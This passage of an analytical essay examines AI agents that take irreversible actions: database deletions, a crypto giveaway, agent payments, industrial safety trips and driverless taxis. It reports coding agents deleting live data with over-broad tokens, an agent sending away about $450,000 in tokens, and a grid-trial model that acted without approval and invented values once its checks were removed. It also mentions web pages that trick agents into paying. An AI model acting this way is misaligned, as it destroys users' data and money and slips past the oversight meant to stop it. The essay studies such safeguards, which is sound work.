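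Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the agent used Railway's interface for programs, which had no such delay. Railway has since added the 48 hours there and now delays the deletion of backups too. Crane, the customer, wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be narrowed at all, while Railway's Abdelwahab says narrower types existed but the website didn't make clear which to choose. Except for a system for outside apps, the types he lists limit which projects a token can reach, not which operations it can perform. A token for managing web addresses in the live project might therefore have been able to delete that project's data.

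Neither incident gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many commands such agents ran without trouble. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly describes another case from the same month as Lemkin's, in which Google's Gemini command-line agent deleted a user's files. Stronger models released since then may well make this kind of mistake less often. But an agent that runs thousands of commands a week needs a very low error rate before people can stop worrying about its worst mistakes.

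### When a payment becomes final

A hosting company can choose to keep deleted data for 48 hours. Someone who sends money has less control, because the payment system sets the rules for getting it back.

Instant bank transfer systems, such as Faster Payments in the UK and FedNow in the US, move money in seconds, and the payer can't cancel afterwards. If the money went to the wrong account, the payer's bank can ask the recipient's bank for help, but getting the money back generally requires the recipient's consent or a court order. A payer can usually cancel a scheduled payment until the day before it is due. Direct debits, where the recipient collects the money, are also easier to reverse. In the euro area's standard scheme, a consumer has eight weeks to reclaim the money without giving a reason.

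Card payments take longer to become final. The customer's bank approves the purchase and reserves the money, and the shop's bank normally receives it a day or more later. Even then, the customer can dispute the payment, and her bank can take the money back from the shop's bank through a chargeback. Card networks often allow about 120 days for this, but only on particular grounds, such as fraud or goods that never arrived. If an agent buys the wrong boots with the customer's card and she disputes the payment, the shop can reply that she authorised the agent to shop for her. Whether she gets the money back may then depend on whether she can prove what instructions she gave it.

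A network of computers, rather than a bank, adds each cryptocurrency transfer to a shared record. Once enough of the computers have confirmed a transfer, no operator can reverse it, and the sender can get the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it. People often wait about an hour before treating a large Bitcoin payment as final, while transfers on Solana, a faster network, become final in seconds.

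An organisation can reduce the harm from an agent's spending mistakes, without improving the model, by giving the agent a card instead of a cryptocurrency wallet.

### An agent gives away its tokens

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by a developer writing as pashpashpash, describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde. In February 2026, the developer gave the agent a social media account, a wallet containing $50,000 in cryptocurrency, and permission to do whatever it wanted. A stranger created a cryptocurrency token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for money online.

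Then the session crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. The developer started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. After reading them, the agent continued giving tokens away, but it missed that its wallet already held about 52 million of them. When someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens, checked the balance and mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought. It sent all of them, worth about $450,000 at the market price.

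Early reports suggested a different cause. ForkLog reported one user's theory that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens and misplaced the decimal point. The developer's explanation is better supported because he could see the agent's records, although he also had a reason to blame a crash rather than an arithmetic error.

The tokens would have sold for less than $450,000. SolanaFloor reported that the recipient sold them all for about $40,000, probably because there weren't enough buyers. The experiment was also partly entertainment, and a company's finance department would presumably not run an agent for that purpose. But the error was an ordinary one that a bookkeeper taking over from a colleague could also make, by mistaking an old balance for a new receipt. The bookkeeper would probably ask someone before giving away half a million dollars, which this system did not require the agent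 to do.

A limit of $500 per transfer would have stopped the payment whichever explanation is right.

### Recording what the user authorised

A bank may be able to see what a shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's report from a banking conference, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, is meant to fill that gap. Google has since announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it is handing ownership to the alliance, an industry association. A group there, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using AP2 as one basis for a common standard.

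AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two modes. In the first, the user sees the final basket and approves it, so the agent only advises. In the second, she approves limits in advance and the agent buys without her. Suppose she wants walking boots for up to £120 by Friday:

1. The agent drafts an authorisation, called an open mandate, containing those limits. The user approves it on a screen that a language model must not control. The signed mandate names the agent's digital key, so another agent can't use it.
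2. The agent finds a pair, and the shop sends a signed list of the items and the price.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. The payment mandate contains a digital fingerprint of the shop's list, so nobody can attach it to a different basket.
4. The shop checks the basket against the user's limits, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment. Both must use ordinary deterministic code for this.
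5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the agent tries to spend £1,200, the check should fail before any money moves. If the customer later disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts show what she approved and what the shop sold.

The record has limits. The agent writes the first draft of the mandate, so if it leaves out the boot size and the user doesn't notice, boots in the wrong size will still match the mandate and pass verification. The standard also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected, to prevent it from buying several pairs. But it relies on the agent to follow this rule, even though it elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so payment companies would be wise to keep their own record of used mandates. A fraudulent shop can also offer boots for £110 and never send them. In the RUSI commentary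 *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, Arzu Abbasova asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks the agent rather than the customer. A signed mandate would help establish what happened, but AP2 leaves others to resolve disputes.

### Who answers for an agent's payments

In November 2026, the US bank Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Under terms like these, a signed mandate could help a customer if her agent exceeded her limits, but it could help the bank just as much if she had approved limits that were too loose.

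The same month, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money, arranging borrowing or making investments at speed and scale, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). A company whose product does these things may need the regulator's permission to operate, and a product that begins as an information service may need it later. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026).

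When a firm uses an agent, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for its regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). This doesn't directly contradict Wells Fargo's position, which concerns agents that customers bring to the bank rather than the bank's own. But a customer is much less able than a bank to test an agent before relying on it, so making her responsible puts the risk on the party least able to reduce it.

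Detailed rules are still to come. In October, the FCA announced plans for a framework covering an agent's identity, the authority its user has given it, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

### How much an undo is worth

The value of being able to reverse a mistake can be calculated. Suppose an agent's action gains 10 units when it is right, which happens 95% of the time, and loses 300 when it is wrong. The expected value is

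0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = 9.5 − 15 = −5.5.

An agent that is right 19 times in 20 does more harm than good when each mistake costs 300, because the expected value is 9.5 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5. If someone can undo each mistake for 20, the expected value rises to 9.5 − 0.05 × 20 = +8.5, even though the model makes just as many mistakes.

Alternatively, a reviewer could check each action before it takes effect. If the review lowers the value of each action by 1, stops 80% of the errors and blocks no correct actions, the error rate falls to 1% and the expected value is 9.5 − 0.01 × 300 − 1 = +5.5.

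| Arrangement | Expected value per action |
|---|---|
| No review, errors permanent | −5.5 |
| Review, errors permanent | +5.5 |
| No review, errors reversible for 20 | +8.5 |
| Review, errors reversible for 20 | +8.3 |

Reviewing reversible actions makes the result slightly worse. It prevents four errors in every 100 actions, which saves 80 units, but the 100 reviews cost 100 units. When errors are permanent, preventing the same four saves 1,200 units, far more than the reviews cost. This is a good reason to let agents edit test databases freely but check every deletion of a live one.

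However, the undo may fail. If it succeeds with probability r, and a failed attempt leaves the full loss of 300, the expected value is −5.5 + 14r. The undo must succeed at least 39% of the time for the action to be worth taking, and about 79% of the time to match the review. An owner who has never tried to restore a backup doesn't know r. Lemkin and Crane were both luckier than they first thought, but the undo could easily have failed.

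Some errors also do damage before anyone reverses them. If a rental firm loses a day's business because its database was deleted, the repair cost has to include that loss. The calculation also depends on someone noticing the mistake. People usually notice a missing database quickly, but a payment of the usual size to the wrong supplier may go unnoticed for months.

### Safeguards at the commit point

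Narrow permissions would have prevented both deletions. The agent in Lemkin's project needed only the test database, and Crane's token needed only to manage web addresses. Permissions should also expire, since a token that lasts for years can end up in a forgotten file. Railway now offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. The connection has a fixed list of tools, but an agent can still misuse one of them, or bypass the connection if a usable account-wide token is still on the disk. Abdelwahab's claim that the list makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

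A spending cap limits the damage from errors that nobody predicted. In the example above, the action becomes worthwhile once the largest possible loss falls below 190. The cap has to apply to the total as well as to each payment, because an agent limited to £100 per payment can still spend £100,000 by making a thousand payments. The cap will also block some correct large payments, which a person can approve individually.

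Delaying an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it. Abdelwahab advises putting the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". Delaying a deletion causes almost no inconvenience, since few people urgently need data to be gone. Delaying a payment is more disruptive because a supplier may be waiting for the money. A 48-hour delay achieves little if nobody checks the pending actions or if the agent can shorten the delay itself.

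Backups protect against an agent's mistake only if the same mistake can't destroy them. An agent that can delete a database should not have permission to delete its backups, and someone should practise restoring them. Backups can't reverse a payment, because the recipient already has the money.

A fixed rule can check each proposed action just before it runs. The software would check details of the request, such as the amount and the recipient, and ignore the agent's reasons for making it. A rule that no gift may exceed the tokens just bought would have been enough to stop Lobstar Wilde's gift. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells systems that combine agents, rules and human review, describes a similar division of work in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026). In his approach to insurance claims and lending decisions, agents interpret documents, fixed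 rules apply where an answer must always be the same, and people handle the unusual cases. However, somebody has to think of the rules in advance and keep the facts behind them up to date. A rule against deleting live data would not protect a live volume that the system has labelled as a test one.

### Should a model ever authorise an action?

Windley's *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* argues that one component should decide whether a policy permits a request, another should enforce the decision, and neither should ever be a language model. He writes, "If your access control lives in a prompt, it isn't access control." His main subject is which data a model may read, but the argument applies at least as well to deleting data. Crane, who called system prompts "advisory, not enforcing", reached the same conclusion from experience.

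If the model that proposes an action also authorises it, one misunderstanding can defeat both steps. A fraudulent web page that persuades an agent to pay will probably persuade it to approve the payment too, but the page won't affect a spending cap in the payment software. Designers of industrial safety systems separate control from protection for a similar reason. This is a better argument for separate authorisation than Windley's, which is that language models aren't deterministic or consistent. A model that gave repeatable answers could still approve the wrong deletion.

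But the PocketOS deletion passed a deterministic authorisation check that involved no language model. Railway's software verified the token and correctly found that it permitted the deletion. The permission was far too broad, and the software could not check whether the deletion made sense. Windley's rule is therefore necessary for serious actions but not sufficient. Enforcement code also has bugs. Crane cites a Cursor employee's admission that the tool's plan mode, which is supposed to stop an agent from changing anything, had failed to enforce that restriction.

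Asking a person before every action can prevent errors, but it soon takes a lot of time. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the user spends an hour and forty minutes a day approving them. Nearly all will be harmless, so she will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. In the worked example, if tiredness cuts the share of errors she stops from 80% to 40%, the expected value falls from +5.5 to −0.5, so it would be better not to use the agent, even though it still asks her before every action.

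Asking users for approval less often can make them safer. If only six of the 200 actions delete live data or move money, the user can read and check those six in three minutes. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the name of the volume or replying to a text message. An email would not work if the agent can read the user's inbox. The request should also show what the software will do ("delete the live bookings database") instead of the agent's summary ("fix the login problem").

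A second model could help choose which cases a person should review, as long as it can add checks but not remove them. It might have flagged deleting a storage volume as a strange way to fix a login problem, which no fixed rule at Railway did. If it wrongly stops an action, the user loses a minute or two, which matters little unless a payment is urgent. The cap, the delay and the narrow token still apply if it misses something.

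## Safety decisions in power, water and factory control

Engineers were limiting what computers could do in factories, power stations and waterworks long before anyone set limits on AI agents. They use the term operational technology for computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pump that adds chlorine to drinking water. A mistake in these systems can injure people within seconds. Many plants therefore have a separate safety system that shuts a process down when a measurement crosses a limit.

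Safety systems act without human approval, so machines have been making final decisions about physical danger for decades. People disagree about whether a language model could make these decisions too.

### A pressure vessel and its trip

Suppose a chemical plant has a vessel that normally runs at 10 bar and might burst above 20. A control system measures the pressure and adjusts the feed valve to keep it near 10. At 12 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator can step in. At 15 bar the safety system closes the feed and opens a vent, whatever the control system and the operator are doing. Engineers call this a trip. If the trip fails, a spring-loaded relief valve, which needs no computer, opens at 18 bar.

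The trip has its own sensor, logic and valves. If it shared a sensor with the control system and that sensor's reading stuck at 10 bar, the control system would keep feeding the vessel and the trip would not detect the rising pressure.

Engineers set the pressure limit for an automatic shutdown well below the bursting pressure, because a missed shutdown could lead to an explosion, which can't be undone and could kill people. They accept some false alarms because the plant loses some production but can restart.

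Operators cannot always make an electricity grid safe by shutting it off. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) gives the example of the Texas winter storm of February 2021. Record cold pushed demand to 69 gigawatts, compared with a typical winter peak of 57, and operators cut power to millions of customers to stop the whole grid from collapsing. People would have been in danger whether or not the operators cut the power.

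### What the cyber agencies advise

In December 2025, nine government agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre (ASD's ACSC) led the writing. The guidance is voluntary, and its four principles are that owners should understand the risks of AI, check that they need it for the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

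According to the agencies, machine-learning models that make predictions from sensor data typically work in the lower layers of a plant, from the sensors and local controllers up to the supervision of the whole site. Language models typically work in the business layers above, often on data copied out of the plant.

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can hallucinate and give operators false information. They also warn that models can become less accurate as a plant changes, respond too slowly for real-time control, and reach conclusions that nobody can explain to an auditor.

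The guidance still allows a model to predict that a generator will fail next month or to recommend an action to an operator. AI may also control equipment directly, and some modern local controllers already run small, pre-trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. The agencies advise limiting direct control when no human is in the loop, and they want the plant to fall back on conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

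Their definition of AI includes some conventional safety systems, so they can't be objecting to automated safety decisions in general. But they don't specify how reliable a language model would have to be to change their minds.

### How often a trip may fail

The international standard IEC 61508 sets targets for safety functions that rarely have to act, expressed as the probability that the function fails when the plant needs it. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. In the example, a demand occurs whenever the pressure reaches 15 bar.

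For hardware, HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a simplified formula:

average probability of failure on demand = dangerous failure rate × time between tests / 2.

A valve can stick at any time between two tests, so on average the fault stays hidden for half the interval. If the trip develops a dangerous fault once in 50 years and engineers test it every year, the probability that it will fail when needed is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1%. If the pressure reaches 15 bar once in ten years, the trip will fail to stop a dangerous rise about once in 1,000 years. Testing every six months would reduce that to about once in 2,000 years. The formula assumes that repairs are quick and that the trip is needed no more than about once a year.

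Software fails because of mistakes that are in the code from the first day, not because it wears out like a valve. Each mistake causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it arrive. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that IEC 61508 sets its numerical targets for the whole safety function, not the software alone. But a safety trip can't meet its target if its software fails too often, so the target still limits how often a language model inside it could fail.

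Ladkin calculates how many demands in a row the software would have to handle correctly to support each of the standard's targets, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
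| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

The 95% column follows the same 3/n rule as the limit on failures in Utah's prescription trial. At one demand every ten years, a single vessel would take 30,000 years to produce 3,000 demands. A simulator that produced one a minute would take 50 hours, but it is much harder to show that the simulated demands are like the real ones.

### When past tests stop counting

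*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that the calculation treats the probability of failure as constant over the product's life. Ladkin argues that this holds only if future inputs have the same distribution as the tested ones, the software starts each demand in a known state, and someone notices every failure.

Small differences between plants can violate these conditions. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If the new plant occasionally produces that combination and the old one never did, a long clean record at the old plant will not reveal the problem.

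A language model that gets a fresh prompt for each demand could start from the same state every time, but an agent that keeps a memory of earlier conversations doesn't, because its next decision may depend on something an operator typed last week.

When a supplier replaces the model with a new version, the plant has different software and, strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero. Changing the prompt or the reasoning setting can have the same effect. In the triage experiment, a different reasoning setting was enough to change how models weighed missed emergencies. The software part of the standard sets requirements for any organisation that modifies safety-related software (IEC, 2010). An owner could avoid the problem by running a frozen copy of the model on the plant's own computers, but would then miss the improvements in newer models.

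The plant can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a waterworks tests a model that closes the intake when the water looks contaminated, and the model handles 3,000 demands correctly. The waterworks then switches from a river to a reservoir, where one demand in 20 involves a type of algae that the tests never included. If the model misses a tenth of those, it fails on at least 1 demand in 200, five times the 1-in-1,000 rate that the tests seemed to rule out.

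The old tests still have some value, since engineers may have good reasons to think that the model will cope with the reservoir. But 3,000 demands without a failure no longer support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so the engineers would be relying on those reasons instead.

### Trials on simulated grids and plants

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) reports the most detailed recent trial, which used a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. A language model chose which analyses to run for a control-room operator. Ordinary software did the calculations, checked each request and blocked any action with side effects until the operator approved it. The main model completed 93.7% of 590 runs successfully.

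In a further test with four models, the system's safety rules held in all 1,416 runs. No model used a forbidden tool, exceeded its step limit, acted without approval or gave the operator a number that the software hadn't produced. When the researchers removed the checking software, the main model carried out, without approval, all 45 actions that needed it. It also invented values in all 30 runs where data was missing.

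The perfect safety record is therefore mostly evidence about the checking software. The runs repeated 118 fixed tasks, so they do not show that the rate of rule violations is below about 0.2%, as the same number of independent samples of real operation would. The models were fairly small, so the success rate may understate what a leading model could do. The language model's role was to interpret requests, and replacing it with fixed rules reduced the share of successful runs from 94% to 82%.

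An approval step doesn't guarantee that the approved action is correct. In three of 60 runs, the model proposed an action on one power line when the request had named two. The test program took the operator's role and approved proposals automatically, so the trial doesn't show whether a human operator would have noticed the omission.

Other grid trials have gone well on simpler tasks. In *AgentiGrid* (2026), agents using four language models set up and ran grid simulations and issued the correct commands in all 120 sessions, though this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.5%. *GridMind* (2025) also found consistent solutions across models when the models left the calculations to conventional software. Both trials used simulations, so a wrong command would not have damaged real equipment.

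*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) used GPT-4o to advise the operators of a test rig that imitates a reactor's cooling system. The model recommended moving the control rods in steps of 5% with 30-second pauses, and asked for more information when a situation was ambiguous. This advice was sensible, but a few good answers are not enough to estimate how often the model would be wrong.

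*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University, proposes a larger role for models, which would plan how a plant recovers from a fault. A set of rules or a simulation would check each step before any equipment moved. *OperAItor* (2026), also from Imperial, provides a way to test this on a simulated chemical plant with 22 alarms and eleven safety functions. It compares different ways of checking the model's proposals by how often the plant stops, how much money it makes and how many proposals the checks reject. These measures show how the model's decisions affect the plant, whereas agreement with an expert does not.

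### What grid operators use now

Grid operators have mostly kept language models in an advisory role. California's grid operator is testing one that checks requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that human operators will keep the final decision. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the first measure of success is how much time the tool saves. Saving time matters when hundreds of requests arrive every day, but measuring it wouldn't show whether the tool had missed a dangerous conflict between two requests.

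PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, uses AI to review applications from new power plants, but its chief strategy officer wrote in October, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). The same month, Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported that inconsistent outputs and poor audit trails were holding back wider use of AI. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would not be able to trace what an AI system had read and why it had acted.

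AI tools for grid operators are starting to give advice as well as information. *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from the US power industry's research institute, EPRI, presents a tool that lets operators ask questions about grid alarms in plain English. The tool keeps operational data separate from the language model, which EPRI says eliminates hallucinations. Separation can stop the model from altering the data, but the model can still misinterpret an alarm. Such errors matter more now that the 2026 version also suggests basic actions.

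### The case for giving models more authority

Conventional safety software also fails in ways that its designers don't expect. Ladkin describes a moderately critical program whose developer assured the assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Generative models are therefore not the only opaque software, although an engineer can at least read conventional code line by line to find the fault.

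Human operators have limits too. Kroposki reports that a grid control room can receive 1,000 alarms an hour. Operators cannot investigate every one, and missing an important alarm may lead to a serious mistake. Vyas and colleagues add that plants rely most on operators when a fault falls outside the preset rules, which is also when they have the least guidance.

Kroposki describes an assistant that would sort the alarms and then ask the operator yes-or-no questions, such as whether to change the generators' output because the frequency is falling. This could save minutes. But an operator who is too busy to read the alarms may press "yes" every time, which would leave the final decisions in an emergency to the model.

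Larson (2026) reports in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* that the two US power companies have used AI to save $20 million by optimising which plants generate power, and up to $100,000 an hour through better forecasting. These savings are a good reason to use AI in running a grid, but they don't depend on letting a language model make safety decisions.

### Is the problem the kind of model or the lack of proof?

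The agencies' main objection is that AI may not be reliable enough. This objection would weaken if models performed well in enough realistic tests. The rate of hallucination also matters, since a model that invented a reading once in a million demands would fail less often than many valves.

*NuHF Claw* (2026), a paper on nuclear control rooms, raises two objections that sound more fundamental. The first is that language models are random, though engineers can largely remove the randomness, as the work on repeatable answers showed. The second is that giving a model unrestricted authority undermines defence in depth, the practice of using several independent layers of protection. This is a strong argument against letting one model both run the vessel and decide when to trip it, but a much weaker one against a model that adjusts the feed valve and has no access to the trip.

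A language model is harder to verify than a simple automatic shutdown rule because it has far more possible inputs. A typical pressure sensor might have 4,096 possible readings, and an engineer can test the shutdown rule on every one. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token inputs. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them, so any evidence that the model is safe depends on future inputs resembling the tested ones. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but this limit will remain unless someone finds a way to prove how a model behaves on untested inputs.

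Ordinary code seems a better choice than a language model for triggering the trip (the automatic shutdown) itself. Comparing a pressure with a 15 bar limit takes one line of code, and even an excellent language model would be slower and harder to verify. Engineers could still use a model to look for hazards that their rules miss, then write any new rule in ordinary code and test it before installing it.

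No fixed rule covers recovery from an unusual fault, so the alternative to the model is an operator. No operator has handled 3,000 such faults without a mistake either, and it would be unfair to require that of the model alone. The plant should instead compare the two on the same simulated faults, including some with a flood of alarms. If the model did clearly better, requiring the operator to decide could make the plant more dangerous. But unusual faults are rare and differ from one another, so representative tests are hardest to build for the cases where a model might help most.

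Keeping the trip separate makes such an experiment safer, but the model's mistakes can still cause harm. In the earlier example, the pressure reached 15 bar once in ten years and the trip failed on 1% of demands, so protection failed once in 1,000 years. If a model running the vessel pushed the pressure to 15 bar every year, protection would fail once in 100 years with the same trip. If the model instead let the pressure reach 15 bar only once in 20 years, protection would fail once in 2,000 years.

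The owner can measure this without waiting for an accident. A company with 100 such vessels would normally see about ten trips a year. If a model controlled them and trips rose towards 100 a year, the company would know within a few months that the model was making the plant more dangerous.

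## Driverless taxis: a learned system that acts without human approval

Waymo runs taxis that decide when to turn, brake and pull out with nobody in the driver's seat. A mistake such as pulling out in front of a motorcyclist can cause a collision that no one can undo. A chemical plant can shut down a process when its control system makes a mistake, but a driverless taxi often has no equally safe option, because braking hard in fast traffic can itself cause a crash.

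No one could approve each decision in time. A car going 30 miles per hour would travel more than 130 feet while someone in a control room looked at a screen for three seconds. The realistic alternative is a human driver, who also acts without waiting for approval. Software and people can therefore be compared on the same kind of final decision, and the results of that comparison are the strongest evidence so far for letting a learned system act alone.

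### How the car chooses a path

Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a large model with three main parts. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) so that the car can react quickly. The second is a vision-language model, which relates images to concepts expressed in words. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini, and then on Waymo's own driving data, to help the car interpret rare and complicated scenes. Both parts send their output to the third, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car.

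Generating a path can be much like generating a sentence. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk on Waymo's research, Vanhoucke presents MotionLM, a 2023 model that predicts how several road users will move. Its architecture is similar to a language model's, but its vocabulary consists of small movements instead of words. If a cyclist is approaching a parked van, such a model might give a high probability to the cyclist swerving around the van and a lower one to the cyclist braking. *EMMA* (2024) describes a model even closer to a chatbot. It is built on Gemini, takes in camera images and writes the planned path as plain text. Both are research models, so they are better evidence of how similar the two tasks are than of what runs in the taxis.

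Waymo uses a separate AI-based layer to monitor every path its driving system proposes, instead of sending the path straight to the steering. Waymo (2026) argues in a blog post that this layer is needed because people can't easily understand how a single network makes decisions when it turns raw images directly into steering commands. The whole system, rather than the part that generates the path, makes the final decision.

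How much the safety layer protects passengers depends on how independent it is of the World Decoder, which also produces signals for validating paths. If the safety layer relies heavily on those signals, it could miss an object that the decoder missed. Engineers avoid this problem in pressure vessels by giving the automatic shutdown its own sensor.

A driverless taxi's planned path is easier to check than most of what a language model writes. Software can calculate whether the path would cross a pedestrian's predicted position, but no similar calculation shows whether a prescription is right for a patient. Some road rules are harder to check because they require interpreting the scene, as when a lane behind a row of cones is physically clear but closed to traffic.

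Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, accepts that the comparison with language models includes their faults. He told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car has "no click reboot or reload or refresh" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

### What remote staff can do

A Waymo car can request help from a person when it encounters an unusual scene. In a 2024 description of the service, the company said that its staff could answer queries from the car, mark a lane as closed or suggest a path, but that the car's software stayed in control and could reject the suggestion. Staff can help when a car has stopped behind a delivery van and its software can't determine whether to wait, but not when a child runs into the road, because the car has to react before anyone could read a request.

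Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to calling this autonomous driving because remote staff assist the cars. Waymo says on its safety page that an outside audit found its remote assistance consistent with autonomous operation under industry standards. The safety record measures the cars and their remote staff together, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform without that help.

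### The record over 271 million miles

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
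| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals here are calculated from the published rates and differences. They account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rates. The last interval is wide because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58.

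If the comparison is right, average human drivers would have had about 841 more injury crashes than the driverless taxis over those miles, so a rule requiring a person behind the wheel would have made the trips more dangerous.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that the federal road safety regulator requires, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The data for human drivers come from police records and official mileage estimates for the same counties. Both sets of data exclude freeways. Waymo also gives more weight to the human crash rate in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy city streets are more dangerous than quiet suburbs.

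The most debatable step is an adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo raises the human rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that, by a national estimate, aren't reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. The airbag comparison uses no adjustment and still finds 82% fewer crashes, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

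The average driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with taxi drivers, or with drivers who aren't impaired, would be valuable, but the data don't exist, and nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit funded by insurers, reached a similar result by another method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human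 drivers in the same areas, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The two analyses differ on individual cities. Waymo's figures show a reduction in injury crashes of 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, while the institute found reductions of 35% and 71% in all reportable crashes. Both may be correct, since they cover different years and kinds of crash. But a city deciding whether to admit the taxis shouldn't rely heavily on a figure for one city.

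Much of the remaining harm may be outside the cars' control. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

Both comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo supplies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. If the cars are especially good at avoiding intersection crashes, such crashes should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This method can't show how often the cars crash, but its results are consistent with both comparisons.

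The software also keeps changing. Reimer told Sataua that today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Waymo combines data from all its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison, and it says it tests each new version before release. Although most of the miles are recent, the record is better evidence of how well the company develops and tests its software than of how safe its latest version is.

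### Why deaths are harder to compare

Fatal crashes are so rare that even this distance is too short. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule from Utah's prescription trial, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is lower takes

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

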